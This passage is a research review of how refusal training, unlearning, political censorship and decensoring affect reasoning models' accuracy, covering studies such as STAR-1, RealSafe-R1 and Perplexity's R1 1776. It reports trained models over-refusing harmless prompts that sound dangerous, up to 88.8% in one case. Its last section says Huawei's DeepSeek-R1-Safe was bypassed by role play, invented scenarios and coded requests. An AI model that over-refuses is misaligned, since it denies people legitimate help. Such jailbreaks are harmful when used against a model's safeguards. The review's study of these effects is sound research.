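Jiang and colleagues partly answer this question by training a 7B and an 8B reasoning model on each of two datasets. The full SafeChain set has 40,000 prompts, 22,112 of them harmless, with responses from a distilled R1 model that reasons before it answers. For comparison, they built WJ-40K, which has the same prompts with answers from GPT-3.5, an older chat model that writes no separate reasoning.

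After training on WJ-40K, the 7B model's score on LiveCodeBench fell from 39.3% to 14.5%, and the 8B model's from 40.4% to 17.4%. The 8B model's score on MATH-500 also fell, from 86.6% to 70.0%. After training on SafeChain, both LiveCodeBench scores stayed within half a point of their starting values. The two datasets use the same prompts, so the difference must come from the responses. More than half of the prompts called for an ordinary helpful answer, which makes the missing reasoning a more likely cause than the refusals. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two, though, because about 45% of the prompts are harmful, and GPT-3.5's responses differ from a reasoning model's in more than length.

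Other features of the Safety Tax training make it a poor guide to what a developer's political training would do. Its data covered many kinds of harm and nothing else, so it had no examples of when the model should keep thinking. DeepSeek's models seem to have learned a much narrower rule, since they almost never skip their reasoning on everyday prompts. In Naseh and colleagues' Taiwan experiment, the gap between the trained model and the control on MATH-500 was only 3.4 points, whereas s1.1-32B lost 42.8 points after training on DirectRefusal.

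Leaving out harmless examples probably does not cause such a loss by itself. Zhang, Loye and colleagues removed their 100 harmless prompts from the versions with reasoned refusals and retrained the 7B model. Its reasoning scores stayed close to the original, while over-refusal rose as high as 54.7%. Huang and colleagues did not test whether harmless examples would protect a model trained on DirectRefusal.

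The Safety Tax experiment also used a high learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, it was five times the rate Jiang and colleagues used. Zhang, Loye and colleagues tried several rates on the 7B model, got the best balance at 5 × 10⁻⁶, and saw a marked decline in reasoning at higher ones. The experiment used the same rate for DirectRefusal and SafeChain, so the rate alone cannot explain why one did so much more damage than the other. But a lower rate might have reduced the damage from both.

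Finally, Huang and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, and they caution that their result may not carry over to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek finished R1 with reinforcement learning, which tends to disturb existing skills less.

### Refusals that keep the reasoning

Several teams report that they made reasoning models safer with little or no loss of reasoning accuracy. All of them trained on refusals that included proper reasoning, so their results don't contradict the DirectRefusal result. However, they conflict with the milder Safety Tax finding that SafeChain also lowers accuracy.

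Jiang and colleagues reported that training on SafeChain raised the 7B model's score from 83.4% to 83.6% on MATH-500 and from 39.0% to 63.4% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks. The HumanEval gain is suspiciously large for a safety dataset. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, measured the same model at 73.8% on HumanEval before any safety training, so Jiang and colleagues' starting score was evidently low because of how they ran the test, which made an apparent improvement possible.

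The 8B model's rise from 5 correct answers to 13 on AIME came from single attempts, with the software always choosing the most probable token. In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) retested the original and the SafeChain version, averaging over several randomly sampled attempts. Accuracy fell from 50.57% to 40.48%, a loss of ten points where the first paper had found a gain of 27. The other differences in the retest, on mathematics, science and programming, were under two points in either direction. Wang, Tu and colleagues also retested SafeChain and found that the full set lowered the average over five benchmarks from 60.4% to 59.7% for the 7B model and from 44.2% to 40.0% for a 1.5B one. SafeChain probably lowers accuracy a little, more in the smallest model, but far less than DirectRefusal does.

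STAR-1 is a set of 1,000 harmful requests. Wang, Tu and colleagues gave R1 a written safety policy for each request, had it reason about the policy and refuse, and kept only examples that GPT-4o scored 10 out of 10 on every criterion. They then trained five distilled R1 models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, for five passes over the set, which took only 40 weight updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The change in average accuracy ranged from −3.0 to +1.3 points across the models, with a mean fall of 1.1.

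That average weights AIME and MMLU-Pro equally, although MMLU-Pro is by far the most precise of the five benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, the changes were −1.3 points for the smallest model and +0.5, +0.3, +0.4 and +1.2 for the others. STAR-1 therefore causes almost no loss in broad multiple-choice knowledge and reasoning, except in the smallest model.

Wang, Tu and colleagues also trained models on a version of STAR-1 with the reasoning removed. These models were less safe than those trained with the reasoning, and the gap was largest for the smallest model, which gave safe responses 54.1% of the time instead of 90.3%. The experiment could also have directly tested how thought suppression affects reasoning accuracy, but they measured only safety.

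RealSafe-R1 used far more refusals (15,000) and no harmless examples. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues asked R1 to look for risks as it reasoned and to refuse when it found clear ones. They then trained five distilled models on the result in a single pass, at one tenth of the Safety Tax learning rate. They argue that the models kept their reasoning ability because the training text came from R1 and so resembled what the distilled models already write. Huang and colleagues make a similar guess about why DeepSeek's 32B model answered only two fewer GPQA questions correctly after training on SafeChain, also written by an R1 model. Training on text unlike the model's own produces distribution shift, and six-word thoughts are an extreme example.

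The claim in RealSafe-R1's subtitle, that the method does not compromise reasoning, is slightly too strong. The average score rose for four of the five models, but that average includes TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. All five models improved on TruthfulQA, by 3 to 8 points. Without it, the average over mathematics, science and programming fell by 0.8 to 1.9 points in four models and rose by 1.2 in the fifth. These changes are small, and much of the difference comes from AIME, a mathematics test.

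The main damage in RealSafe-R1 was over-refusal. The 7B version fully refused 88.8% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, up from 8.4%, but scored 94.9% on MATH-500, slightly more than before. The 32B version's refusals rose from 4.8% to 18.8%. One refused question was "How do I best execute a risky plan?" A model can evidently refuse very readily and keep almost all of its mathematical ability, provided it has learned to reason before refusing.

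The largest model in any of these studies is R1, with 671 billion weights. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) at the telecoms company China Unicom fully fine-tuned R1 and its six distilled versions on about 50,000 examples. Their work is closer than the others to political suppression, because their safety benchmark includes matters such as "inciting separatism". R1's accuracy at recognising that category rose by 72 points.

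Reasoning scores changed little. On MATH-500, the changes among the distilled models ranged from −3.1 to +1.1 points. On GPQA, they ranged from −1.8 to +5.0 points across the series, and R1 itself fell the most. The team had expected safety data alone to harm reasoning, so they mixed in chain-of-thought examples. Their result therefore shows that a developer can avoid a large loss, but it does not show how much the safety examples alone would have lowered scores.

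Training on refusals may harm programming more than mathematics, even when the refusals include reasoning. All seven China Unicom models scored lower on LiveCodeBench, by 0.3 to 4.1 points, as did all five RealSafe-R1 models, by 0.6 to 3.6. Four of the five STAR-1 models got worse on HumanEval. None of these losses is convincing alone, and models that share training data are not independent tests, but so many small losses are hard to attribute to chance. However, when Zhang, Loye and colleagues trained their four models on carefully prompted refusals by R1, two improved on LiveCodeBench and two got worse.

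## Whether the cut-off thought or the training method causes the loss

Training on Huang and colleagues' DirectRefusal data could have damaged reasoning in two ways. Every thought in the data is the same six words, so the model may have learned a general habit of not thinking and applied it to algebra and chemistry. Or the text may have been so unlike the model's own writing that learning it disturbed all of the model's reasoning, which is the distribution-shift explanation. A developer who wants a model to avoid a political topic would need to include proper thoughts in the refusals if the habit caused the damage, but could keep the refusals curt if unfamiliar text caused it, as long as the wording resembles the model's own writing.

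The loss function that supervised fine-tuning minimises shows why unfamiliar text might do harm:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log f_θ(thoughtᵢ, answerᵢ | promptᵢ)

Here f_θ is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to the thought and answer in each of N training examples. It is a product over tokens, and training raises the raw score of each correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. This factor is 0.05 for a token with 95% probability and 0.99 for a token with 1% probability. Text in the model's own style should therefore change the weights less than text in an unfamiliar style.

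If the model has learned a habit of cutting its thoughts short, it should write little or no reasoning on unrelated problems, and training it on refusals with longer thoughts should prevent the damage. If distribution shift is the cause, its reasoning could get worse without getting shorter. In that case, training on long refusals unlike the model's own writing should still do damage, while short refusals in its own words should do little. The refusals in DirectRefusal are both short and unlike the model's own writing, so their effect can't show which explanation is right.

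### Refusals in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, changed the wording of refusals while keeping the decision to refuse. They worked mainly with s1.1-7B, a smaller model from the same family as the one in the Safety Tax experiment, and three training sets: DirectRefusal, STAR-1 and R1-ACT. R1-ACT has 859 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. Each thought starts with a restatement of the problem and a judgment of whether it is harmful, then either ends there or continues to a solution.

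Before training, the researchers asked s1.1-7B to restate each original thought and each answer in its own words. They kept the original text if the rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or contained phrases such as "rewrite" or "in other words", which suggested that the model was commenting on the task. They then fully fine-tuned one copy of the model on the original examples and another on the rewritten ones, using the same loss function and learning rate, for five passes each.

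The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column is the average share of safe responses on three sets of harmful requests.

| Training text | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | Average accuracy | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (s1.1-7B) | 39.9 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 28.7 | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| DirectRefusal | 25.8 | 10.2 | 26.6 | 11.5 | 18.5 | 99.5 |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 37.9 | 65.6 | 71.1 | 20.1 | 48.7 | 96.3 |
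| STAR-1 | 31.3 | 54.3 | 66.3 | 11.0 | 40.7 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 34.8 | 64.4 | 69.7 | 7.6 | 44.1 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 24.7 | 20.0 | 35.2 | 4.3 | 21.1 | 98.4 |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 31.3 | 59.0 | 60.0 | 18.9 | 42.3 | 98.4 |

Rewriting recovered about three quarters of the accuracy lost to DirectRefusal, over half of the loss from R1-ACT and a fifth of the loss from STAR-1. The models stayed almost as safe, but their average accuracy was still 9 to 16 points below the original model's.

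The habit explanation does not easily explain the R1-ACT result. R1-ACT's examples contain structured reasoning, yet they reduced the model's accuracy almost as much as the fixed six-word thought did. Thinking before refusing, which protected the larger models of Zhang, Loye and colleagues, was evidently not enough here. But R1-ACT's harmful examples also end abruptly, following the assessment with a fixed sentence to the effect that no further consideration is necessary, and then an empty answer. A model could learn to stop at the same point on other questions. The model trained on R1-ACT scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options and guessing would score about 10%. A score that far below chance means that many answers were missing or unreadable, which may be a sign that the model had learned to stop early.

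The rewritten R1-ACT examples still have empty answers, and the model trained on them scored 18.9% on MMLU-Pro, so empty answers alone can't explain the damage. The fixed closing sentence might explain it, because the published example of a rewrite no longer contains that sentence.

### Whether rewriting also lengthened the thoughts

The improvement could come from extra thinking if the rewritten thoughts were longer, but the examples that Xie and colleagues print show no sign of this. One DirectRefusal thought changes from "I should not answer this question!" to "For safety, I must not answer this question." The rewritten STAR-1 thought looks more compact than the original, with a labelled decision and a plan for the reply. However, the researchers give no average lengths, and their 5,000-token limit would have allowed some very long rewrites.

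The ranking of the datasets by damage is also evidence against thought length as the cause. STAR-1, which has long reasoning, did the least damage among the original sets, but among the rewritten sets DirectRefusal did the least, even though its thoughts appear to be by far the shortest. If the damage came from models learning to think as briefly as their training examples, DirectRefusal should have done the most damage of the rewritten sets.

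Rewriting changed the variety of the text as well as its familiarity. The original DirectRefusal set repeats one sentence a thousand times, which a model could easily learn as the standard opening to any reply. The rewritten set presumably has many different sentences, which are harder to learn that way. Training on a thousand thoughts from another model that were varied but equally short would show whether familiarity or variety helps, but Xie and colleagues did not try this.

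The same training set can also damage some models much more than others. s1.1-7B lost 17 points after training on STAR-1. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports losses of only 2.5 to 4.7 points in three distilled R1 models, averaged over mathematics, programming and general knowledge. In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three Qwen3 models trained on STAR-1 scored 0.6 to 2.2 points below the untrained models, which had a tool for looking up safety rules.

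R1 wrote the STAR-1 refusals, so familiarity could explain why training on them does little damage to distilled R1 models. But s1.1 also learned to reason from text that R1 wrote. It learned from only about a thousand examples, and Sheikh's experiment with repeated mathematics solutions suggests that skills learned from few examples are easy to disturb. Xie and colleagues also used a learning rate five times higher than in the original STAR-1 experiment. Either the small number of examples or the higher learning rate could account for much of the gap, even if writing style played no part.

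### Signs that the models had stopped thinking

Xie and colleagues argue that a model's reasoning gets worse as its output becomes less similar to what it used to write. They trained s1.1-7B on 100, 300 and 600 DirectRefusal examples and compared each version's MATH-500 answers with the original model's, using two measures of shared wording and two of shared meaning. As the number of examples rose, similarity fell and accuracy dropped from 56.6% to 16.4%. When they kept the number at 600 and rewrote a growing share of the examples, similarity rose and accuracy increased from 29.0% to 66.4%.

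The correlation fits both explanations, because a model that stopped thinking would also write answers unlike its old ones. Xie and colleagues attribute the low overlap in wording to the models repeating refusal phrases from the training data. They noticed those phrases in answers to harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but they measured the overlap on mathematics. If their account is right, the models were also writing "I should not answer this question" in mathematics, as one would expect under the habit explanation.

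The larger s1.1-32B showed a similar sign. After DirectRefusal training, its accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.4% on MATH-500, but from 94.1% to 58.1% on the much easier GSM8K. Zhang, Loye and colleagues' 32B model likewise lost more on the easier of two mathematics tests, which suggested that it was skipping its thinking rather than losing ability. Short, plain questions may trigger the curt reply more often because they resemble the harmful questions in the training data. With rewritten data, the 32B model scored 88.3% on GSM8K and 85.0% on MATH-500. Its average over four tests was 68.4% before training, 47.0% after training on the original data and 60.1% after training on the rewritten data.

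Over-refusal alone doesn't explain the losses. Xie and colleagues gave the 7B models harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as questions about how to kill a computer process. The untrained model accepted all of them. Acceptance fell to 49.8% after DirectRefusal, 49.2% after STAR-1 and 81.2% after R1-ACT. The R1-ACT model accepted many more harmless prompts than the STAR-1 model but was about half as accurate on the reasoning tests. Sun and colleagues found the opposite order of refusals with a distilled 7B model, which refused 39% of the same kind of prompt after R1-ACT and 30% after STAR-1. Over-refusal seems to depend on the starting model as much as on the training set.

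Training on just ten examples, instead of about a thousand, still raised the share of safe responses from 38.3% to 89.3% for DirectRefusal, 98.2% for STAR-1 and 88.4% for R1-ACT. The models also often refused harmless prompts. The R1-ACT version, whose ten examples were all harmful, answered only 43.8% of them. Xie and colleagues did not report reasoning scores for the ten-example models, but accuracy was far higher after training on 100 examples than on 600. Much of the damage therefore probably comes from training that continues long after the model has learned to refuse. That would fit the lack of clear damage in Naseh and colleagues' Taiwan experiment, which used at most 30 censored answers.

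### How far the scores can bear this reading

The tests allowed each model 5,000 tokens for its thought and answer together. Reasoning models often need more, and a model that runs out gives no answer. This may be why s1.1-7B scored only 28.7% on MMLU-Pro before any refusal training, half the 57.4% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model of the same size with no separate reasoning. The token limit also makes very low scores hard to interpret. The model trained on rewritten STAR-1 data scored 7.6% on MMLU-Pro, again below guessing, and it may have thought for too long rather than too little.

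The mathematics scoring software may have missed correct answers that came without separate working. The chat model scored only 19.2% on MATH-500, while the 32B model from the same family scored 65.2% in Huang and colleagues' tests, and the difference in size seems too small to explain the gap. If the software often missed such answers, part of the apparent loss after DirectRefusal would come from the change in answer format.

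The model trained on 600 original DirectRefusal examples also scored 16.4% in one experiment and 29.0% in the other, under what looks like the same condition, and Xie and colleagues don't say why. That gap of almost 13 points is larger than the whole benefit of rewriting STAR-1, but much smaller than the 55-point gain on MATH-500 from rewriting DirectRefusal, so the DirectRefusal gain is very probably real. The size of the underlying loss is less certain. Huang and colleagues trained s1.1-32B on the same data, with the same learning rate and number of passes, and measured 48.8% on MATH-500 where Xie and colleagues measured 74.4%.

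### The same refusals with a smaller change to the weights

A more direct test keeps the six-word thoughts and changes only the training method. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained three distilled R1 models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, on DirectRefusal, fully fine-tuning one copy of each for five passes and training another with LoRA for ten. Full fine-tuning made the models safe but clearly worse at mathematics, science and programming. LoRA made them about as safe and kept their reasoning scores close to the originals, though a few fell slightly, such as the 14B model's programming score.

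The LoRA copies were trained on the curt thoughts twice as many times and lost far less. So training on cut-off thoughts is not enough to cause a large loss, even when the wording is foreign to the model and never varies. This counts against both explanations in their simplest form. Either the full fine-tuning taught a broader rule than "don't think about harmful requests", or it damaged skills unrelated to refusing.

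A remark in the appendix suggests that the broader rule was part of the cause. The standard software for the programming tests starts every reply with a sentence that introduces a Python script. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed that sentence because it forced the fully fine-tuned model to write code when it would otherwise often have refused. (The sentence also made ordinary reasoning models skip their thoughts, which may be why Jiang and colleagues measured such a low programming score before safety training.) So at least some of the programming loss was refusal, which isn't evidence that the model had forgotten how to program.

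Xue and Mirzasoleiman attribute the loss to unnecessary changes to the weights. They used stable rank, ‖ΔW‖_F² ÷ ‖ΔW‖₂², to estimate how many independent directions a weight change ΔW uses. This is the squared total size of the change divided by its squared size in the strongest direction. In most layers of the 14B model, full fine-tuning produced a stable rank of about 40 to 100. A rank-one LoRA update, the smallest possible, gave the best or nearly the best balance of safety and reasoning. It worked about as well when they changed only the middle third of the layers.

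They support this with a simplified model in which an old skill and a new one are both linear maps. If training on the new skill updates every weight and runs until it converges, the old skill is lost completely. With LoRA of rank r, the error on the old skill satisfies

error ≤ C × Δ ÷ d + a small term

where C is the error after complete forgetting, Δ is the number of ranks beyond what the new skill needs, and d is roughly the number of directions over which the old skill is spread. LoRA should therefore work well when the new behaviour is simple and the old skill is complex. Refusal is a good candidate for a simple behaviour, since earlier research has often traced it to a single direction in a model's activations.

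The researchers assume that reasoning is spread over many directions but did not measure whether it is. They tested the theory on a small chat model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, where LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and following instructions. That fits their prediction, but the model was also much smaller than the others. Real refusal training stops long before it converges, which is probably why full fine-tuning damages reasoning without erasing it.

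Xie and colleagues combined the two remedies by training s1.1-7B on rewritten DirectRefusal data with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the original weights in four bits each to save memory. The model then gave safe responses 98.7% of the time and averaged 59.2% on the reasoning tests, slightly more than before training. Training on the original data didn't change safety at all, and five of that model's eight scores exactly match the untrained model's, so the training probably barely changed the model. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's LoRA models did learn to refuse from the same original data, but at a learning rate five times as high. The comparison by Xie and colleagues may therefore show that a model can learn familiar text at a lower learning rate, as the loss function would suggest, but it doesn't show that LoRA needs rewritten text.

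Another remedy freezes the weights on which reasoning depends most. Xie and colleagues describe a method called RPSA that picks them out with the diagonal of the Fisher information, the average squared effect of each weight on the log-probability of a text:

Fᵢ = E[(∂ log p ÷ ∂θᵢ)²]

RPSA freezes the weights with a high Fᵢ on reasoning text and trains only the others on refusals. It is based on the assumption that refusal training does its damage by overwriting particular weights. If a model trained this way kept its accuracy after learning the six-word thoughts, that would be good evidence for interference between skills, but Xie and colleagues did not test RPSA.

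### Reinforcement learning on the model's own text

Reinforcement learning largely removes the gap in writing style, because the model trains on its own attempts. Sun and colleagues first fine-tuned distilled R1 models on refusals for 100 prompts. They then rewarded the models for assessing the risk in their thoughts, keeping harmful content out of both their thoughts and their answers, making the two agree, and offering useful advice. The training mixed in mathematics, programming and general questions, along with harmless requests that sound dangerous.

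They also corrected each update so that learning about safety would not directly oppose reasoning. Let g_s be the gradient for safety and g_r the gradient for reasoning. If their inner product is negative, a step that improves safety makes reasoning worse. The method then removes the conflicting part:

g̃_s = g_s − [min(0, g_s · g_r) ÷ ‖g_r‖²] g_r

When the gradients don't conflict, the minimum is zero and the correction changes nothing. The correction guarantees that a very small step in the safety direction doesn't harm the measured reasoning objective. Larger steps can still harm it, and training can still damage skills that the mixed-in questions don't cover.

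Average scores on mathematics, programming and knowledge hardly changed, going from 45.9% to 47.4% for the 1.5B model, from 65.5% to 64.8% for the 7B model and from 73.4% to 73.8% for the 14B model. The gradient correction may have contributed little to this. Without it, the 7B model scored 90.6% on MATH-500 instead of 93.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Standard reinforcement learning with a single reward for safe responses lowered the averages by only 0.9 to 3.8 points. The claim that the method eliminates the safety tax is a little too strong for the 7B model, which solved about 66 of 166 programming problems before the training and 56 afterwards.

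These results fit both explanations. The models learned from their own text, and the rewards also required them to think before refusing. Rewarding short refusals with no thinking before them would separate the two, but Sun and colleagues did not do that.

Wang, Wang and colleagues found small losses even with reinforcement learning. They taught Qwen3 models to look up safety rules when a request seemed risky, first by fine-tuning on examples from larger models and then by reinforcement learning. The 14B model averaged 96.8% on MATH-500 before training, 93.8% after fine-tuning and 92.5% after reinforcement learning. It attempted every problem 16 times, so random variation between attempts is unlikely to explain the losses. The researchers suggest that the losses arose because their structured examples differed from ordinary reasoning tasks. That could explain the drop after fine-tuning, but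 it less easily explains the further drop after reinforcement learning, when the model was learning from its own attempts.

The largest reported gain does not help decide between the explanations. *SafeWork-R1* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) reports an average improvement of 13.45% on seven general benchmarks after several stages of safety-oriented reinforcement learning on the image-and-text model Qwen2.5-VL-72B. But the starting model did not write out long chains of reasoning, and the first stage taught it to. The gain may come entirely from learning to reason, and a model that already reasoned well might have gained nothing from the same safety training.

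### Unlearning the reasoning on a topic

Some researchers try to remove a topic from a model's thoughts altogether. Unlearning is further training that aims to erase chosen knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, and to leave the rest alone. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, found that a standard method removed hazardous facts from a reasoning model's final answers but still left clues in about a fifth of its thoughts. They therefore added a loss that attacks the thoughts directly:

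L_unthink = average of ‖M_θ(r) − c·u‖²

M_θ(r) is the model's internal activations on reasoning r about the hazardous topic, u is a random vector, and c sets its size. Minimising this loss scrambles those activations.

On its own, the added loss also severely damaged reasoning on other subjects. The average score on AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond fell from 52.7% to zero in an 8B model, and from 65.7% to 16.9% in a 14B one. The researchers then added a second loss, which keeps the activations on worked mathematics close to the original model's. With it, the averages recovered to 52.6% and 63.0%, while the hazardous material stayed out of almost all thoughts. The recovery depended heavily on the strength of this second loss. The 8B model scored 40.0% on MATH-500 at a quarter of the final setting and 84.2% at the full setting.

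Unfamiliar writing probably didn't cause this collapse. Wang, Fan and colleagues obtained the reasoning on the hazardous topic by putting the marker that opens a thought in front of pieces of the forbidden text, so it should have been close to what a reasoning model normally writes. The training seems to have disrupted something that thoughts on every subject share, until the mathematics examples led the model to distinguish between them. Scrambling activations disrupts a model much more than teaching it to refuse, so the size of the loss is weak evidence about the effects of political suppression. The result still makes the habit explanation more believable, and it suggests that including ordinary reasoning examples in the training mix protects effectively against the loss.

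The protection preserved only part of what the models knew. On MMLU, an older and easier test than MMLU-Pro, the 8B model fell from 53.0% to 46.4% and the 14B model from 73.4% to 68.4%. The standard method, which doesn't include the extra loss on thoughts, caused falls of about the same size, so the falls probably come from erasing the facts.

In *REDaCT*, Maccoby and Wang (2026) tested the protected method on a different task, in which a distilled 8B model had to forget invented authors whose biographies it had learned. On 95% to 100% of questions about those authors, the model's thought became incoherent, and often it never ended. The method also lowered a combined score for answers about other invented authors, real authors and general facts from 0.787 to between 0.549 and 0.585. Fine-tuning the model on "I don't know" answers that included reasoning lowered the score to between 0.631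 and 0.660. Including reasoning in the refusals therefore did not prevent loss on other questions here, though some of that loss may come from the model confusing one set of invented authors with another.

Maccoby and Wang's own method does not change the model's weights. A small separate classifier checks each sentence of the thought. When it detects forbidden information, the software cuts the thought off there and inserts a learned signal that steers the model into a refusal. The combined score stayed between 0.771 and 0.786. The model's thoughts on other subjects change only if the classifier raises a false alarm, and in the largest of the three forgetting tests it raised none on questions about the authors the model was meant to remember.

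## Politically censored models compared with decensored versions

Several companies have modified politically censored models to answer questions they used to avoid, then compared the original and modified versions on mathematics, programming and general knowledge. If censorship had damaged a model's reasoning and decensoring undid the damage, the scores should rise. In the published comparisons, they have mostly stayed level or dropped slightly. This is only limited evidence that censorship is harmless, because decensoring may not repair the damage.

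### What equal scores can show

Suppose a model would have scored 84% on a mathematics test if its developer had never censored it, and the censorship training cost it four points. Another company then decensors the model and measures 80% both before and after. The scores match, but the four points are still missing. The difference between the two versions combines several effects:

change in score = damage undone − new damage from decensoring + benefit of any extra training + chance

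Equal scores for the censored and decensored models may mean that censorship did little damage to reasoning and decensoring had little effect on it. Scores would also be equal if censorship did damage that decensoring failed to repair, or if decensoring repaired some damage and caused about as much. A higher score after decensoring would be ambiguous too, since extra practice at reasoning may itself improve a model.

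Nobody outside DeepSeek can measure the 84% for R1, because the company has never published a version that differs only in lacking the political training. But high scores limit how large the hidden loss can be. If both versions solve 80% of a test, the censorship can't have lowered the score by more than 20 points, so a loss as large as the 43 points on MATH-500 in the Safety Tax experiment would be impossible.

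The test is also better at finding a habit of skipping reasoning than a lost skill. Decensoring often teaches a model to reason about topics where it used to skip reasoning, so it should also weaken a skipping habit that had spread to algebra. It is much less likely to restore geometry skills that censorship training had overwritten, because answers about Tiananmen Square contain no geometry.

### R1 1776

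The best-known decensored model is R1 1776, which the AI search company Perplexity made from the full-size DeepSeek-R1 and released in February 2025. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* quotes the company's account of the training data. Human experts listed about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors, and Perplexity built a classifier to recognise them in several languages. It then collected 40,000 prompts on those topics from users who had agreed to let the company train on their queries, leaving out any with personal details.

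Perplexity fine-tuned R1 on prompts, each paired with a factual answer and a chain of thought in R1's usual style, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from DeepSeek R1* adds that Perplexity did not disclose where the answers and reasoning came from.

The training greatly changed the model's political answers. Perplexity gave both versions more than 1,000 sensitive prompts and had people and language models judge the replies. The original R1 censored about 85% of its replies, and R1 1776 censored none. In an example from eWeek, a user asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. R1 restated China's claim to Taiwan and made no financial prediction, while R1 1776 discussed how China might retaliate against American firms.

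The 85% depends heavily on the prompts and on what the judges counted as censorship. The judges put DeepSeek-V3 at about 73%, for example, far above the 13.4% that Naseh and colleagues measured with their own prompts. But the contrast between R1 and R1 1776 would remain under any plausible definition of censorship.

Perplexity also compared the two models on four public benchmarks: MMLU, MATH-500, AIME 2024 and DROP, which tests counting and arithmetic on facts in a passage. Scores on MMLU, MATH-500 and DROP differed by a few tenths of a percentage point. That difference is one or two problems on MATH-500, and roughly what chance would produce on MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions.

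The AIME scores were further apart, and it isn't certain which model did better. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* gives 79.8% for R1 1776 and 80.96% for the original. But 79.8% is also the score that DeepSeek published for R1, so the article may have swapped the two scores. Or Perplexity may have tested R1 itself and got a slightly different result. *R1 1776*, the description Perplexity published with the model, says only that the two performed "on par".

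The answer matters little, because the gap of 1.16 points is about a third of one AIME problem. Neither score is possible from a single attempt at 30 problems, so both must be averages over repeated attempts. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) found that subtle differences in test conditions could substantially change the scores of R1's distilled models, and a gap this small is well within that variation.

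R1 1776 therefore gives no sign that R1's political training had weakened its mathematics. R1 solved about 80% of AIME problems, so it was unlikely to have a widespread habit of skipping the working. The political training could still have caused a smaller loss that the new training failed to repair. Perplexity also reported no control model, so the new training could have repaired a small loss while causing another that offset the gain.

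Perplexity trained R1 on 40 times as many examples as the Safety Tax experiment used, all on a narrow range of subjects, and R1's accuracy barely changed. The training answers imitated R1's own reasoning, so this result fits the view that much of the harm from fine-tuning comes from distribution shift, meaning training on text unlike what the model would produce itself. It doesn't show that 40,000 short refusals would have done as little harm.

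### A false alarm about long reasoning

Soon after the release, an outside tester, sszymczyk, posted results on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that seemed to show serious damage. The post, *This model performs worse in complex problems compared to the DeepSeek R1*, reported results from lineage-bench, a set of quizzes about family trees. Each quiz gives statements such as "Natalie is Willie's ancestor" and asks how two of the people are related. Quizzes with more people require a longer chain of deductions.

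| People in the quiz | DeepSeek-R1 | R1 1776, first test |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.965 | 0.980 |
| 16 | 0.980 | 0.975 |
| 32 | 0.945 | 0.675 |
| 64 | 0.780 | 0.205 |
| Average | 0.917 | 0.709 |

R1 1776 matched the original on the small quizzes but scored far lower on the largest, at 0.205. That is no better than guessing if each question had five options, and one of the model's answers was "option5 None of the above". All the scores are multiples of 0.005, which suggests 200 quizzes of each size. With that many, the gap on the largest quizzes is about 14 standard errors, too large to be due to chance.

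A Perplexity employee first suspected the limit on output length. DeepSeek's own service did not count reasoning towards the limit, so R1 might have been able to reason for longer. But sszymczyk had accessed both models through the same intermediary, OpenRouter, with a limit of 16,384 tokens, and saw no output longer than about 10,000 tokens.

The reasoning traces suggested a different cause. They began normally but became harder to follow as they went on, with words in capitals, missing or extra spaces, stray accents and misspellings such as "ancesotr". sszymczyk reproduced most of these problems on Perplexity's demonstration page, and the company then found a fault in the system that served the model to users.

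Perplexity's employee reran the 64-person quizzes on an installation without the fault, and R1 1776 scored 0.775, almost the same as R1's 0.780. This was a rough check, since it seems to have used only about 40 quizzes. After the company repaired its service, sszymczyk independently repeated the benchmark and R1 1776 took first place. In a further test with 128 people per quiz, sszymczyk found almost no difference between the models.

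The weights themselves were sound. A large and statistically convincing gap between a censored model and a decensored one can come entirely from the software that runs them, and running the same weights on a second installation is an easy way to check. Here the fault was obvious from the garbled text, but a wrong limit on output length could lower scores less visibly.

The fault behind the false alarm ruined the model's reasoning on 64-person quizzes, but its scores on 8- and 16-person quizzes stayed normal. Testing only the smaller, easier quizzes would have missed the fault. Damage from censorship training could go unnoticed in the same way if it affected only long reasoning.

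### Adding more suppression to R1

Huawei and Zhejiang University instead made R1 more restrictive. In September 2025 they announced DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of the full-size R1 with stricter limits on political and harmful content. DeepSeek apparently took no part. *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架*, the project's own account, describes how the developers built a Chinese and English training set based on laws and "core values", with examples that contained both safety reasoning and safe replies. They used these examples for supervised training, then applied reinforcement learning and tested the model's safety and general performance.

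Huawei said the model was "nearly 100% successful" against common harmful content, including politically sensitive material, toxic speech and incitement to crime, Reuters reporter Baptista wrote. The success rate fell to 40% when users disguised their requests with role play, invented scenarios or coded text. The published account does not give a separate rate for political content.

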